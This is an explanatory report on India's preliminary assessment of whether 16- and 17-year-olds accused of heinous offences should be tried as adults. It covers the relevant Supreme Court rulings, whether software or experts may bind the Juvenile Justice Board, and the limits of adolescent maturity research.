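# Human judgement and algorithms in the preliminary assessment of children accused of grave crimes

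## What is a preliminary assessment of a child, and what turns on it?

In India, a preliminary assessment is an inquiry into whether a court should try a child of 16 or 17 as an adult. It happens only when the child is accused of a "heinous" offence, the gravest category in Indian juvenile law, and it takes place before the trial, while the accusation is still unproven. The Juvenile Justice Board (the Board) conducts it under Section 15 of the Juvenile Justice (Care and Protection of Children) Act, 2015. The Board consists of one magistrate and two social workers, at least one of them a woman.

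In practice, the assessment determines the maximum punishment a child can face. If the Board keeps the case and finds that the child committed the offence, it can order at most three years in a special home, a residential institution for children. If the case moves to the Children's Court and that court tries the child as an adult, it can impose an adult sentence of up to life imprisonment, but not death or life without the possibility of release. According to *When Children are Tried as Adults* (Chauhan and Rizvi, 2026), a convicted child stays in a "place of safety" rather than prison until the age of 21, with schooling, counselling and yearly progress reports. The court then reviews the case and may release the young person, with or without conditions, or send them to jail for the rest of the term.

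Transfer has led to life sentences. Enakshi Ganguly and Bharti Ali, co-founders of the Delhi organisation HAQ: Centre for Child Rights, describe a case from Jhabua district in Madhya Pradesh in IDR, an Indian magazine on development. Two boys aged 16 to 17 had stabbed a 14-year-old to death. The Board transferred them, the Children's Court tried them as adults, and both received life sentences. If the Board had kept the case, neither could have spent more than three years in an institution.

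### From the charge to the Children's Court

The first step is to classify the offence. The Act sorts offences into petty, serious and heinous according to the punishment that the criminal law prescribes, and an offence is heinous when that law sets a minimum of seven years' imprisonment or more. Some grave offences carry a long maximum sentence but no minimum, so they do not meet this definition. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that courts may not ignore the word "minimum" (Singh, 2026, *Preliminary Assessment Or Problematic Estimation*), and a 2021 amendment put these offences in the serious category, where no preliminary assessment takes place.

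So a child's exposure to adult trial depends at the outset on which provision the police write down, and the heinous category takes in some conduct that few people would expect to find there. The National Commission for Protection of Child Rights, a statutory body, gives an invented example in NCPCR's *Guidelines for Conducting Preliminary Assessment under Section 15* (2023). A 17-year-old boy is in a relationship with a classmate of his own age, and her parents allege sexual assault. That allegation alone makes an assessment compulsory. (In the example the Board keeps the case, because the boy had no idea of the legal consequences.)

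The Board must next establish the child's age on the date of the alleged offence. Under the Act, it must look first to a school or examination certificate, then to a birth certificate from a local authority, and only if neither exists to a medical test, usually one that estimates age from bone development. An accused person may claim to have been a child long after the arrest. Singh gives an example in which the police arrest someone for murder in March 2022 and he makes this claim only a year later. The Board accepts it and finds that he was 17 years and one month old on the day of the offence. He is about eighteen and a half by the time the Board completes the assessment, but it has no power to skip the assessment because he is now an adult.

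Meanwhile, a police officer with child welfare duties writes a social background report. A probation officer prepares a longer social investigation report on the child's family, schooling and circumstances and on the alleged offence. This report is due within fifteen days of the child's first appearance. The police must hand over their witness statements within a month, with a copy for the child or the parents. A psychologist or psychiatrist will usually examine the child as well. The Board uses all this to consider four things: whether the child was mentally capable of the offence, whether the child was physically capable of it, how well the child could understand its consequences, and the circumstances in which it allegedly happened. It must presume the child innocent throughout.

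If the Board concludes that an adult trial is needed, it orders the transfer under Section 18(3). At least two members, including the magistrate, must be present for that order. The majority decides, and if there is no majority, the magistrate's opinion prevails. The Board must give reasons and hand the child a copy of the order at once. If it decides against transfer, it hears the case itself under the procedure for summons cases, the simpler trial Indian courts use for lesser charges.

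After a transfer order, the Children's Court must decide for itself under Section 19(1) whether the child needs to be tried as an adult. If it finds no need, it acts as the Board would have done and the three-year ceiling applies again. Section 19(1) uses the words "may decide", but the Supreme Court has read them as imposing a duty.

The second assessment, by the Children's Court, is a weaker safeguard in practice than on paper, according to Chauhan and Rizvi, who practise before the Boards and Children's Courts of Delhi. Where no specialised court exists, the local Sessions Court, the ordinary trial court for grave crimes, also serves as the Children's Court, and they report that many Sessions Courts do not know they have that role. There are no guidelines for the second assessment, and the Act does not require the judge to have a background in child psychology. By the time the file arrives,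 the child may be past 18, sometimes past 21, and the court has little to go on except the first assessment and its own conversation with the accused. Their account is not based on a survey, so it is unclear how common these problems are. But if they are even roughly right, the Board's preliminary assessment carries more weight than its name suggests, and whatever enters the file at that stage, such as a test result or a probation officer's wording, will probably still influence the Children's Court.

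Section 101 also allows an appeal against the Board's decision, whether the Board keeps the case or transfers it. According to NCPCR, the appeal must be filed within thirty days. The court that hears it can call in psychologists and medical specialists, provided they are not the ones who assisted the Board. The Act sends some appeals to the "Children's Court" but this one to the "Court of Sessions". In May 2024 the Supreme Court held that the two terms are interchangeable and that the Children's Court hears the appeal wherever a Children's Court exists. The judgment is available through LawWeb's *Appeal Against Preliminary Assessment Order passed under JJ Act is Maintainable* (2024). As a result, the same court may dismiss a child's appeal against transfer and then have to decide afresh, under Section 19, whether the child needs to be tried as an adult. Anyone aggrieved by an order of the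 Children's Court can appeal to the High Court.

### The three-month limit

The Board has three months from the child's first appearance to finish the assessment. In the same judgment, the Supreme Court held that this limit is "not mandatory but merely directory" (quoted in LawWeb, 2024), so a Board that overruns keeps its power to transfer the child. According to SCC Online's *Is 3-month period for completion of preliminary assessment under Juvenile Justice Act*, the Chief Judicial Magistrate or the Chief Metropolitan Magistrate can extend the period for reasons recorded in writing, and a late expert report counts as a relevant reason.

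That case, from Karnataka, shows how long the process can take. The police apprehended a boy on 3 November 2021 on charges that included rape. Six days later the Board called for a social investigation report. The police did not ask the psychiatric hospital for its opinion until 12 January 2022, and the social investigation report reached the Board on 19 February, more than two weeks after the three months had run out. On 5 April the magistrate ordered a transfer to the Children's Court. The other member present refused to sign and promised a dissent, but never wrote one. A week later he and a colleague, sitting without the magistrate, ordered that the Board should keep the case. The alleged victim's mother, who was the complainant, objected that October. The Board rejected her objection, the High Court reversed the Board, and the boy appealed. When the Supreme Court gave judgment on 7 May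 2024, two and a half years after the police apprehended the boy, the parties were still arguing about which forum should hear the charge.

The boy in Karnataka was on bail during this period, but not every child is. The transfer decision should not affect bail. Under Section 12 of the Act, a child gets bail unless release would bring the child into contact with known criminals, expose the child to danger, or defeat the ends of justice, and the Delhi High Court has held that the same rule applies to children whom a Board has sent for adult trial. Chauhan and Rizvi find that judges often consider the gravity of the charge instead. In July 2025 the Supreme Court granted bail to a child from Chhattisgarh who had spent more than 16 months in custody. None of the lower courts had explained which exception applied to him.

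### Why Parliament created the procedure

Under the previous law, the Juvenile Justice Act of 2000, everyone below 18 stayed in the juvenile system whatever the charge. Pressure to change this came mainly from the gang rape and murder of a young woman in Delhi in December 2012. One of the accused was 17, and press reports called him the most brutal of the group. Children were also among the accused in two gang rapes in 2013, in Mumbai and Guwahati. The government introduced a new Bill in August 2014. According to Vikaspedia's *Juvenile Justice Care and Protection of Children Act 2015*, the stated reason was a reported rise in crimes by 16- to 18-year-olds over the preceding years.

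The parliamentary committee that examined the Bill opposed this part of it. In Singh's account, the committee accepted that the publicised cases had prompted the rethink but said that a few incidents did not justify drastic change. It regarded 16 to 18 as an especially sensitive age and attributed offending at that age to children's surroundings and to ordinary features of adolescence, such as risk-taking and a weak sense of the future. It also warned that India had too few psychologists and social workers to do the assessments properly. The Supreme Court had twice upheld the old rule. The upper house nevertheless passed the Bill in December 2015, amid an uproar over the release of the boy in the Delhi case, and the Act came into force on 15 January 2016.

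### How many children are affected

Most children the police apprehend are aged 16 to 18, the group the change concerned. Singh, citing the National Crime Records Bureau's volume for 2023, puts their share at 79 per cent. That percentage covers offences of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these children face a heinous charge and hence an assessment. The number of undecided cases is also large. In October 2026, Hindustan Times reported a finding from the India Justice Report, an independent study, that more than 55,000 children across 18 states and two union territories were waiting for a Board's decision as of October 2023. That count also includes all ages and all offences.

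Chauhan and Rizvi do not give the number of transfers, which would be the most useful figure to have. They recommend that every Children's Court record how many cases it receives from the Boards, in how many it makes its own decision under Section 19, and in how many it holds the review at 21. Each court would report these figures quarterly to the High Court's juvenile justice committee. Without such records, it is hard to know whether transfer is the exception that the courts say it should be.

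### Should any child be tried as an adult?

Supporters of the procedure argue that some older adolescents commit crimes as grave as any committed by adults, and that a three-year maximum can seem wholly inadequate to a victim's family. Parliament also required a body that includes social workers to decide on each child, rather than sending every 17-year-old accused of rape or murder to an adult trial, and it kept the protections described above. Singh, who has many criticisms of how the assessments work, still thinks the law has to weigh victims' rights and the public's expectations of justice, and he would keep the procedure for repeat offenders only. Justice B. V. Nagarathna of the Supreme Court, who heads its juvenile justice committee, told a conference in October 2026 that the law was "largely clear on paper". Hindustan Times reported that her doubts were about whether the Boards apply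 it with enough consistency, expertise and sensitivity.

Ganguly and Ali object to the procedure itself. To consider a child's capacity to commit "such offence", and the circumstances in which the child committed it, a Board must assume that the accusation is true before anyone has tested the evidence. They add that if a boy tells a psychologist he was on drugs at the time, his statement can count towards his own transfer, yet the law contains no provision for asking his consent first. They also cite the case of a 17-year-old girl in Rajasthan whom a court convicted as an adult for killing her husband after persistent abuse. The High Court found in 2019 that the Board had ordered her transfer mechanically, without considering what had led her to kill him.

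Some of these objections have answers in law. The rules require the Board to presume innocence, and the Delhi High Court held in 2022 that extracting a confession from a child during an assessment is unconstitutional. Better training might prevent another order like the one in Rajasthan. The objection about presuming guilt is harder to answer, because it arises from the questions the Board must answer under Section 15, however well it answers them. Chauhan and Rizvi even call the assessment a sentencing decision made before guilt is established.

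They also argue that the 2015 Act violates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which India joined in 1992. Article 40(3) of the Convention provides for a separate justice system for people under 18. They say that other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, also treat some children as adults for heinous crimes. Anyone who agrees that the Act violates the Convention will have little interest in making the assessment more accurate by any means, because they think the Board should not be making this decision at all. Evidence that the threat of adult trial has reduced offending by 16- to 18-year-olds would matter to both supporters and opponents of the Act, but Singh says that no empirical study supports that claim.

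### Algorithms and the assessment

An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into an output. It can be a table of points that a clerk adds up by hand, or software that has derived its own rules from thousands of past cases. Some algorithms produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or do harm. A risk score does not measure a child's reasoning, self-control, maturity and understanding. These may be called developmental capacity, and Section 15 is largely about them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. It could summarise a social investigation report or draft an order, but its fluent text can contain errors. "Decision-support tool" is the broadest of these terms and covers any software that prepares, organises or analyses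 material for a person who then makes the decision, from a risk score to a checklist that warns the Board when a report is missing.

No tool of this kind is known to be in use in Section 15 assessments. NCPCR describes the procedure in some detail, including who may serve as an expert, who pays them, which reports the Board should read and what it must leave out of its final report, but does not mention software. The Commission chose not to recommend even a particular psychological test, to avoid restricting the experts. Tools could still be used informally. For example, if a probation officer pasted interview notes into a chatbot to tidy up a report, the Board's order would not show it.

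## What must the Board examine and decide for itself?

The Act does not define the four parameters that the Board must assess under Section 15: mental capacity, physical capacity, understanding of consequences, and the circumstances of the alleged offence. The Supreme Court explained them at length in 2022, in a case about a killing at a school in Gurugram, near Delhi, and considered them again in July 2026, in a case from Bihar. In both cases the Court found that a Board had relied too heavily on one expert's report, so the judgments are also relevant to how far a Board could rely on software.

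### The Gurugram case

On 8 September 2017 a boy in Class II, the second year of primary school, died after someone cut his throat in a school toilet. The state police arrested the driver of a school vehicle and two school officials, who later got bail. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's national investigating agency, then took over the case and, on 7 November, arrested a Class XI pupil from the same school. He was 16 years and five months old on the day of the killing. Justice Vikram Nath (2022), in *Barun Chandra Thakur versus Master Bholu & Anr*, calls him "Bholu" to protect his identity.

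The Board first saw Bholu on 8 November. It questioned him, read the social investigation report and asked a clinical psychologist to examine him. The psychologist gave him two intelligence tests and put his IQ at 95. He added that the Board could send the boy to the Institute of Mental Health in Rohtak for further assessment. The Board saw no need for this, since it already knew that his IQ was average. On 20 December it transferred him for trial as an adult.

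The Board drew broad conclusions from little evidence. It noted that Bholu answered its questions confidently. By its account, he explained at his first appearance how he had committed the act, but later gave a version that left himself out and said that the CBI had pressed him to confess. The Board took this change as a sign that he knew how "to cook up a story in order to save himself", and so had adequate mental capacity. It found him physically capable because he was well built. It reasoned that he must have understood the consequences because he was in Class XI and his IQ showed that he was mentally fit. The Board made no finding on the circumstances of the offence, though it did summarise the social investigation report, which described a short-tempered boy who drank alcohol, played the piano well and was upset by his parents' quarrels.

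Bholu's lawyers had asked for copies of the reports, a chance to cross-examine the psychologist, and a postponement until the police handed over their witness statements. The Board refused all three requests and gave his side 30 minutes to look through 35 pages. The Children's Court upheld the transfer in May 2018. The High Court overturned it that October and ordered a fresh assessment within six weeks. The complainant and the CBI appealed, and the Supreme Court ordered that nothing change while the appeals were pending, which lasted more than three and a half years.

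On 13 July 2022 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals. It did not accept all of the High Court's reasoning but agreed that the case had to go back. The psychologist had used two tests, one meant for children up to eleven and a half and the other for children up to 15. The Board had rejected his suggestion of a further assessment without a good reason. It had also hurried. Its three months ran until 7 February 2018, so it could have waited for the witness statements. Nath held that the Act makes the reports confidential to keep them from the public, which is no ground for withholding them from the child. By the time of the judgment Bholu was past 21 and, according to his counsel, had spent four and a half years in custody. The Court left it to the Board or a psychologist to say whether examining him so late would be of any use.

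### What each parameter means

In the Supreme Court's view, the Board's main mistake was to treat mental capacity and the ability to understand consequences as the same thing, which Nath called a "grave error". A child of average intelligence will know intellectually what an action may lead to, but whether the child can act on that knowledge depends on emotional competence. A teenager may know that risky driving causes accidents and still do it for the thrill. The Court added that impulse control, judgement and the ability to delay gratification go on developing until the early twenties. On this reading, the Board could use an IQ of 95 to answer only part of one of its four questions.

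In *X versus State of Bihar & Anr*, Justice J. B. Pardiwala (2026) defines mental capacity as the child's ability to make social decisions and judgements. It includes comprehension, reasoning, any developmental disability and the child's understanding of conflict, and the Board must assess it in relation to the particular offence. He insists that the four parameters are distinct, but he also includes the child's understanding of the consequences of his actions in mental capacity. This brings back some of the overlap that the earlier judgment had tried to remove.

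Anyone without a serious physical or intellectual disability has the capacity to commit an offence, so if this parameter were read literally, the answer for almost every child would be yes and it would be nearly useless. The National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences (NIMHANS), a leading psychiatric institute in Bengaluru, makes this point in guidance notes that Nath reproduces in full. NIMHANS instead has the professional look for factors that have impaired the child's social judgement, such as neglect, abuse, drug use, a mental disorder or difficulty in standing up to peers. The professional ticks or crosses each factor on a short form, drawing on a much longer interview with the child.

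Physical capacity is simpler, though it has been defined in two ways. NCPCR confines it to movement, meaning whether the child can walk, run, lift and throw as the offence would have required. Pardiwala asks more broadly whether a child of this age and physical development could have committed the offence in the manner alleged. Either way, the parameter will probably exclude few 16- and 17-year-olds.

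Section 15 uses the plural "consequences", which Nath reads to include the effects on the victim, the victim's family, the child and the child's own family, both immediately and years later. The child may face imprisonment, lasting remorse and social stigma, for example. Understanding the consequences of a stabbing therefore means more than knowing that it can kill. Nath writes that the consequences are so varied that they "cannot be just linked to a framework", and the Board has to think them through on the facts of each case. NCPCR does offer a rough framework, which separates social consequences (what people will say), interpersonal ones (the loss of a family's trust) and legal ones.

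The circumstances of the offence include the child's possible reasons for it. The 2022 judgment mentions enmity, poverty, greed, threats, stress and bad company, among others. NIMHANS and NCPCR tell assessors to look well beyond the day of the offence, to the child's family, schooling, friendships and experiences of abuse. NIMHANS recommends starting with the mother's pregnancy. This partly answers the complaint that the assessment presumes guilt, since a Board can study a child's life without deciding what he did on the day. But the question about physical capacity still starts from the alleged act.

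However, Pardiwala quotes a 2023 Gujarat High Court judgment that directs Boards to consider the number and nature of a child's earlier cases, earlier periods of probation, any escape from custody, and whether the alleged offence is part of a repeated pattern, along with school record and maturity. Several of these factors are typical inputs to a risk score. They are hard to reconcile with Section 15, because having three earlier cases does not in itself give a boy a better understanding of the consequences of a fourth offence. They are also hard to reconcile with the Act's principle, set out by NCPCR, that the authorities should erase a child's past records except in special circumstances. Pardiwala nevertheless treats past conduct as an important part of the overall assessment.

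### Questioning the child

The Board has to find out what a child understands without drawing out a confession. NCPCR gives invented examples. In one, a 17-year-old is accused of blackmailing a girl with a photograph of her drinking in a bar, and of raping her repeatedly. The Board asks whether he can understand that any girl would suffer unbearable pain if someone forced himself on her. It asks its questions in the third person, using a similar story, so that he never has to speak about himself. It also asks him how people have sexual relations, and treats his answer, together with a medical report, as evidence of physical capacity, though the answer seems to show only what he knows. One member visits his home and school. The Board decides that he can be tried as an adult.

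In another example, a boy kills his stepfather, an alcoholic who beats the boy's mother, by throwing an iron box at him in a rage. A clinical psychologist helps the Board find out whether the boy understood what such a blow could do. The Board also looks into whether he is aggressive with everyone or only with his stepfather. The Board finds that his anger came from what the stepfather did to his mother, and that the death has left him in shock. It keeps his case, as well as that of a boy whom a gang had persuaded that its crimes were lawful. But it transfers a 17-year-old who sexually abused an 11-year-old neighbour to whom he gave maths lessons, because he was in a position of influence and knew what might follow.

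NCPCR also lists questions that the written report might answer. Has the child been a victim of an offence? Who are his role models, and what are his ambitions? Do adults control him, and would he have committed the offence without them? Does he use drugs or have suicidal tendencies?

These examples do not show how the Board should combine the answers. In the stepfather case, failure to understand the consequences seems to be enough for the Board to keep the case, but NCPCR does not state this as a rule and warns Boards not to decide other cases by its examples. The Act does not assign weights to the four parameters either, and Pardiwala says only that the Board must consider them "independently and collectively". A programmer automating the decision would therefore have to invent a formula, because the law does not provide one.

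### The documents and the expert

Besides its own conversation with the child, the Board has four kinds of material to weigh: the social background report, the social investigation report, the witness statements and the expert's report. The social investigation report form has 48 columns, and the probation officer adds an opinion at the end. Pardiwala requires the Board to explain why it accepts or rejects the observations in the two social reports and the witness statements, and to relate those reasons to the four parameters.

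According to NCPCR, the Board must ignore any confession recorded in the social investigation report. Its final report must also omit the child's own statements, detailed observations from the assessment and anything incriminating. These omissions protect the child at trial, but they also mean that a judge checking the Board's reasoning will often need the underlying reports.

Under Section 15, the Board "may" take the help of psychologists, psycho-social workers or other experts. In the Gurugram case, the two sides disagreed over whether this made expert help optional. Nath held that the Board must obtain it unless at least one member is a practising professional with a degree in child psychology or child psychiatry. A Board with such a member may proceed without expert help, but must record specific reasons. The Court was concerned that a Board could otherwise decide a child's future without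 anyone trained to judge a child's mind, since its social workers may have degrees in law or sociology instead.

This ruling left open whether the many Boards that must consult an expert, because they lack expertise of their own, should simply follow the expert's advice.

### The Bihar case

The Supreme Court answered no on 21 July 2026. On the morning of 1 May 2022, in the Saran district of Bihar, a boy went out in a vehicle with the accused and a third boy. The next day cowherds reported a body in the fields, and the boy's mother identified it. The prosecution alleges that the accused, then aged 16 years and four months, cut the boy's throat with a knife, and that the police later found it with his help.

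In June 2022 a majority of the Board decided that the accused lacked the mental and physical capacity to commit the offence and that the Board should keep the case. The magistrate disagreed, finding him capable of understanding what he had done. The dead boy's mother appealed, and in December 2023 a sessions judge at Chapra reversed the majority's decision. The judge noted that the accused had no interest in his own life, did not care if he died, and was a follower of Ravana, the demon king of the Ramayana. A counsellor had reported that he had no proper understanding of the offence.

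His side then argued in the High Court in Patna that the sessions judge should have called in his own experts. By the time the High Court dismissed this challenge in July 2025, the adult trial had begun and five witnesses had given evidence. The High Court also considered that, according to the record, the accused and three other boys had since murdered a guard at their children's home. That happened after the alleged offence, so it is weak evidence of what he could understand in May 2022.

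In the Supreme Court, his counsel argued that murder is not a heinous offence, because the Penal Code punishes it with death or life imprisonment and never uses the word "minimum". Pardiwala rejected this, since a court cannot give a convicted murderer less than life imprisonment. He also held that a judge hearing an appeal may decide whether to call fresh experts. The judge reviews the Board's order and the material behind it, and does not assess the child directly.

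The judgment describes an expert's report as "one significant input among several considerations". The Board's members must apply their minds independently to everything before them. The Board "cannot abdicate its responsibilities by mechanically adopting the conclusions of the expert" and must check whether the rest of the material supports those conclusions. In support, Pardiwala cites a 2019 Delhi High Court decision that a Board is free to disagree with a psychologist.

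The judgment is less clear about what this Board did wrong. In paragraph 61, Pardiwala records that the Board considered both the counselling report and the social investigation report. In paragraph 84, he says that the Board reached its conclusion solely on the expert's opinion and that the majority did not mention the two social reports at all. Perhaps the order referred to the social investigation report without discussing its contents, but Pardiwala does not say so. The sessions judge had faulted the Board for ignoring the counsellor, the same expert on whom Pardiwala later said it had relied too much. This confusion makes the case a poor illustration of the legal rule that the Court laid down, though it does not affect the rule itself.

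The outcome is also troubling when compared with the Gurugram case, where a defective assessment that went against the child led to an order for a new one. In Bihar, the defective assessment favoured the child, and the Court let the reversal stand. The difference has a procedural explanation, because the High Court had already sent the Gurugram case back, while an appeal judge in the Bihar case had substituted his own conclusion. But Pardiwala does not report what the two social reports recommended, so a reader cannot tell whether a Board that weighed them properly would have chosen an adult trial.

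### The Children's Court must decide too

Eight days before the Bihar judgment, the Supreme Court enforced the duty of the Children's Court to make its own decision under Section 19(1). Justice Aravind Kumar (2026), in *Sagar versus The State of Haryana*, dealt with the death of Mandeep Kumar in October 2018. The accused was sixteen and a half. The Board found that he had the mental and physical capacity to commit the crime and transferred him, and the Children's Court went straight to trial. It convicted him of murder and sentenced him to 14 years' rigorous imprisonment, and the High Court upheld the decision.

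On 13 July 2026 the Supreme Court set the conviction aside because the Children's Court had never made its own reasoned determination that the accused needed to be tried as an adult. Saxena (2026), in *SC Insists On Fair Assessment Before Juvenile Is Tried As Adult*, reports that the judges thought even a remote possibility of wrongly trying a child as an adult was impermissible. They saw no point in sending the case back, since the man was 24 and had spent more than six years in custody, and no court could now meaningfully assess his mental capacity at the time of the crime. They directed Children's Courts nationwide to pass a reasoned order under Section 19(1) before doing anything else with a transferred case. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Role of Children's Court under the Juvenile Justice Act* (2026), failure to do so invalidates the entire trial.

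In April 2026 the Supreme Court also considered the case of a boy who had spent well over two years in an ordinary jail. The High Court thought he could be tried as an adult, but the Supreme Court said this required both the Board's assessment and an independent evaluation by the Children's Court, and neither had taken place, according to The Indian Express' *‘Systemic failure’*. The Orissa High Court has likewise held that the Children's Court must make its own assessment whatever the Board has reported, according to LiveLaw's *S.19 JJ Act* (2026).

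Not every procedural failure overturns a conviction. Mittal (2026), in *JJ Act*, reports that in August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a juvenile whom a regular criminal court had tried as an adult, and set aside only the sentence. That case appears to have arisen under the 2000 Act, which had no transfer procedure, so the court had not skipped one. Pardiwala does not mention any Section 19(1) order in the Bihar case, although the adult trial was already under way.

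### From human experts to software

These rulings support an argument that a Board may not hand its decision to a program. It runs as follows.

1. The Act names who decides. Section 15 gives the preliminary assessment to the Board, and Section 19 gives the second decision to the Children's Court.
2. Whoever decides must apply an independent mind to all the material.
3. Whoever decides must give reasons that a higher court can review.
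4. A human expert therefore cannot bind the Board, even when the law obliges the Board to consult one.
5. So a program cannot bind the Board either.

The first four steps have firm authority. Nath writes that only the Board and the Children's Court have the power to carry out the assessment, and that even the Supreme Court may only check whether they have exercised it lawfully. NCPCR calls the Board "solely responsible" and says that an expert's report cannot serve as the final one. Pardiwala is the source for the duty of independent thought, and treats written reasons as a safeguard that makes judicial scrutiny possible. The fifth step is an inference, because both judgments concern human experts and neither considers advice from software.

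This inference is fairly safe. A psychologist has a place in the statute, has met the child and can answer questions about the report. If a professional with those advantages cannot bind the Board, it is hard to see how a program without them could. A program that could take in every document in the file would still not bind the Board, even if the psychologist in Gurugram failed to settle the matter because he had measured only intelligence. The second premise concerns who does the reasoning, and a Board that adopts a conclusion without checking it has failed in its duty, wherever the conclusion came from.

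If the argument is sound, a state could not adopt a rule that transfers every child above a certain score, and a Board could not lawfully sign whatever a program recommended. The argument does not show that a program would decide worse than a Board. Parliament could also change the first premise by amending the Act. Rules written specifically for AI in courts are a separate constraint.

The best reply is to accept all this and rely on the words "other experts" in Section 15. A program is not an expert under the rules, which call for experience of working with children in difficult circumstances. NCPCR goes further and asks for a practising professional with a degree in child psychology or psychiatry. But such a professional may use instruments. None of the judges in the Gurugram case objected to a psychologist using tests; the complaint was that the psychologist had used tests meant for younger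 children. NCPCR also asks the Board to record which tests the experts gave. A psychologist could presumably score a test by computer, or consult a more sophisticated program, and put the result in the report. The Board would then weigh it with everything else.

This reply shows that the rulings do not exclude software altogether. It does not justify delegation, because the program's output is then evidence, and the Board must be able to test it. The members would need to know what the program measured, which children it was developed on, and how it produced its result from this child's answers. If the psychologist cannot explain that, the Board can accept or disregard the result, but it can't check it against the rest of the file as Pardiwala requires. The child's lawyer would be in a similar position. In Gurugram, the defence had too little time with thirty minutes to read 35 pages, and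 an unexplained score would give it even less to challenge.

A Board's reliance on a score can also be hard to detect on appeal. In the Gurugram case, which involved no software, the psychologist only reported an IQ and suggested where the Board could get a fuller assessment. The Board used the IQ to settle both mental capacity and the understanding of consequences, and the higher courts could see the mistake because the Board had written down its reasoning. A Board that knew the later case law could rely on a score just as heavily and still write an order that discussed all four parameters and every report, leaving an appeal judge little way of telling that the score had decided the case.

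## Can tests show what one child was capable of at the time of the offence?

Psychological tests can measure some of the abilities that the four parameters concern, such as memory, planning and resistance to pressure from friends. A test result shows how a child performed on the day of the test compared with other people. The Board needs to know what the child was capable of at the time of the offence, possibly while angry, frightened or in a group. Working this out from a test result takes several inferences, most of them weak.

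### How adolescents differ from adults on average

Psychologists call thinking in calm conditions "cold" cognition, and thinking under strong emotion or the influence of other people "hot" cognition. A 16-year-old who can explain at his desk why fighting is stupid may join a fight an hour later because his friends are watching. One common explanation is that the brain regions involved in seeking rewards mature earlier than those involved in controlling impulses. The review *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* cites a study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30 in which reasoning and memory matured by 16, but self-control in social situations did not mature until the twenties.

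Most such research came from the United States and other Western countries. *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) extended it to eleven countries, including India. The researchers tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30, each in a single two-hour session. To measure cognitive capacity, they asked participants to repeat digits backwards, complete a working-memory exercise, and produce as many words as possible in a minute.

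Four other tasks measured what the researchers call psychosocial maturity, meaning self-restraint when faced with emotion, excitement or risk. Participants answered questions about going along with their friends and chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They also played a card game in which some decks lost money in the long run, and solved a puzzle while a computer timed how long they waited before their first move.

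On average, cognitive capacity rose steeply from the age of 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. The researchers call this a "maturity gap" and recommend two legal age limits, one at about 16 for situations where people can decide without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and one at 18 or later for situations where immaturity may distort judgement.

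The 425 Indian participants broadly fit this pattern. Icenogle and colleagues report that their cognitive capacity rose until about 16, with a small further rise towards 30, while their psychosocial maturity rose at a steady rate over the whole age range. Indian 17-year-olds were therefore, on average, less psychosocially mature than Indians in their twenties. But because the rise was steady, the data give no particular support to 18, or any other birthday, as the point at which immaturity ends.

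The Indian evidence is also thin. The researchers aimed for 60 people in each of seven age groups, so roughly 60 young people represent Indians aged 16 and 17. All of them lived in or near cities and had answered a flyer, a newspaper advertisement or an invitation by word of mouth. The study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone as they grew up. It also tested self-control with a card game in a quiet room, which demands less restraint than a quarrel in the street.

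In *Coming of Age* (2018), her doctoral dissertation on the same data, Icenogle was more cautious about countries other than the United States. She found "numerous deviations" from the American pattern. In Kenya and Jordan, for example, at least one of the two measures showed no clear relation to age, and in some countries self-regulation reached adult levels no later than cognitive capacity did. She thought separate age limits were reasonable "at least in the U.S." but said it was unclear whether the results should shape policy elsewhere. The 2019 paper recommends separate limits without confining them to the United States.

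This research is most useful to a Board in deciding what to examine. Most 16- and 17-year-olds reason about as well as adults when calm, so a test of reasoning will seldom distinguish one accused child from another. They are more likely to fall short of adults in self-control. But a prosecutor could also use the research against a child. If planning a crime depends mainly on cold cognition, a 17-year-old who spent a week planning a killing probably had an adult's capacity to plan it. That argument is reasonable, but a Board can use it only by assuming that the child planned the killing, which is for the trial to decide.

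### From the average to one child

Suppose, for illustration, that adults average 100 on some measure of maturity and 16-year-olds average 92.5, and that the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 15 in both groups. The gap between the averages is then half a standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 31 per cent of 16-year-olds score above the adult average, and a randomly chosen 16-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen adult about 36 per cent of the time. Even if the gap were a full standard deviation, about 16 per cent of 16-year-olds would score above the adult average.

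A child's age is therefore weak evidence of that child's maturity. Testing the child gives better evidence, but then the Board needs a threshold. The adult average would be a poor choice because half of all adults would fail to reach it. The right threshold depends on how much maturity the law should require before someone is punished as an adult, which psychology can't determine.

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, examine this problem across many kinds of evidence. Scientists mostly study groups and state their findings as probabilities, while a trial court has to reach a definite conclusion about one person. They call general findings "framework" evidence, for instance that self-control matures later than reasoning. Applying such a finding to the person in the case gives "diagnostic" evidence, for instance that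 this boy lacked an adult's self-control. An expert may have good grounds for the general finding but none for applying it to that person, so a judge should examine the two separately.

American courts are inconsistent about whether experts may apply general findings to a particular case. They usually let a psychologist explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes but not say whether this eyewitness was mistaken. Yet they let firearms examiners testify that a cartridge case came from a particular gun, which the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) describes as impossible to establish. On adolescents, the brief states that no sign in the brain identifies a mature person and that there is "no single psychological test that directly reveals how well developed an individual person is".

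In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court avoided the problem by making a rule for the whole group. It abolished the death penalty for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, partly because even expert psychologists find it difficult to tell passing immaturity from lasting corruption. In *Miller v. Alabama*, it banned mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles convicted of homicide, but still let judges impose life without parole case by case. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience points out that no neuroscience research could help judges make that choice.

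India went from a group rule to individual assessment in 2015. Framework evidence can help justify a fixed age limit like the one in the Act of 2000, but Section 15 of the 2015 Act requires a finding about each child, which calls for diagnostic evidence.

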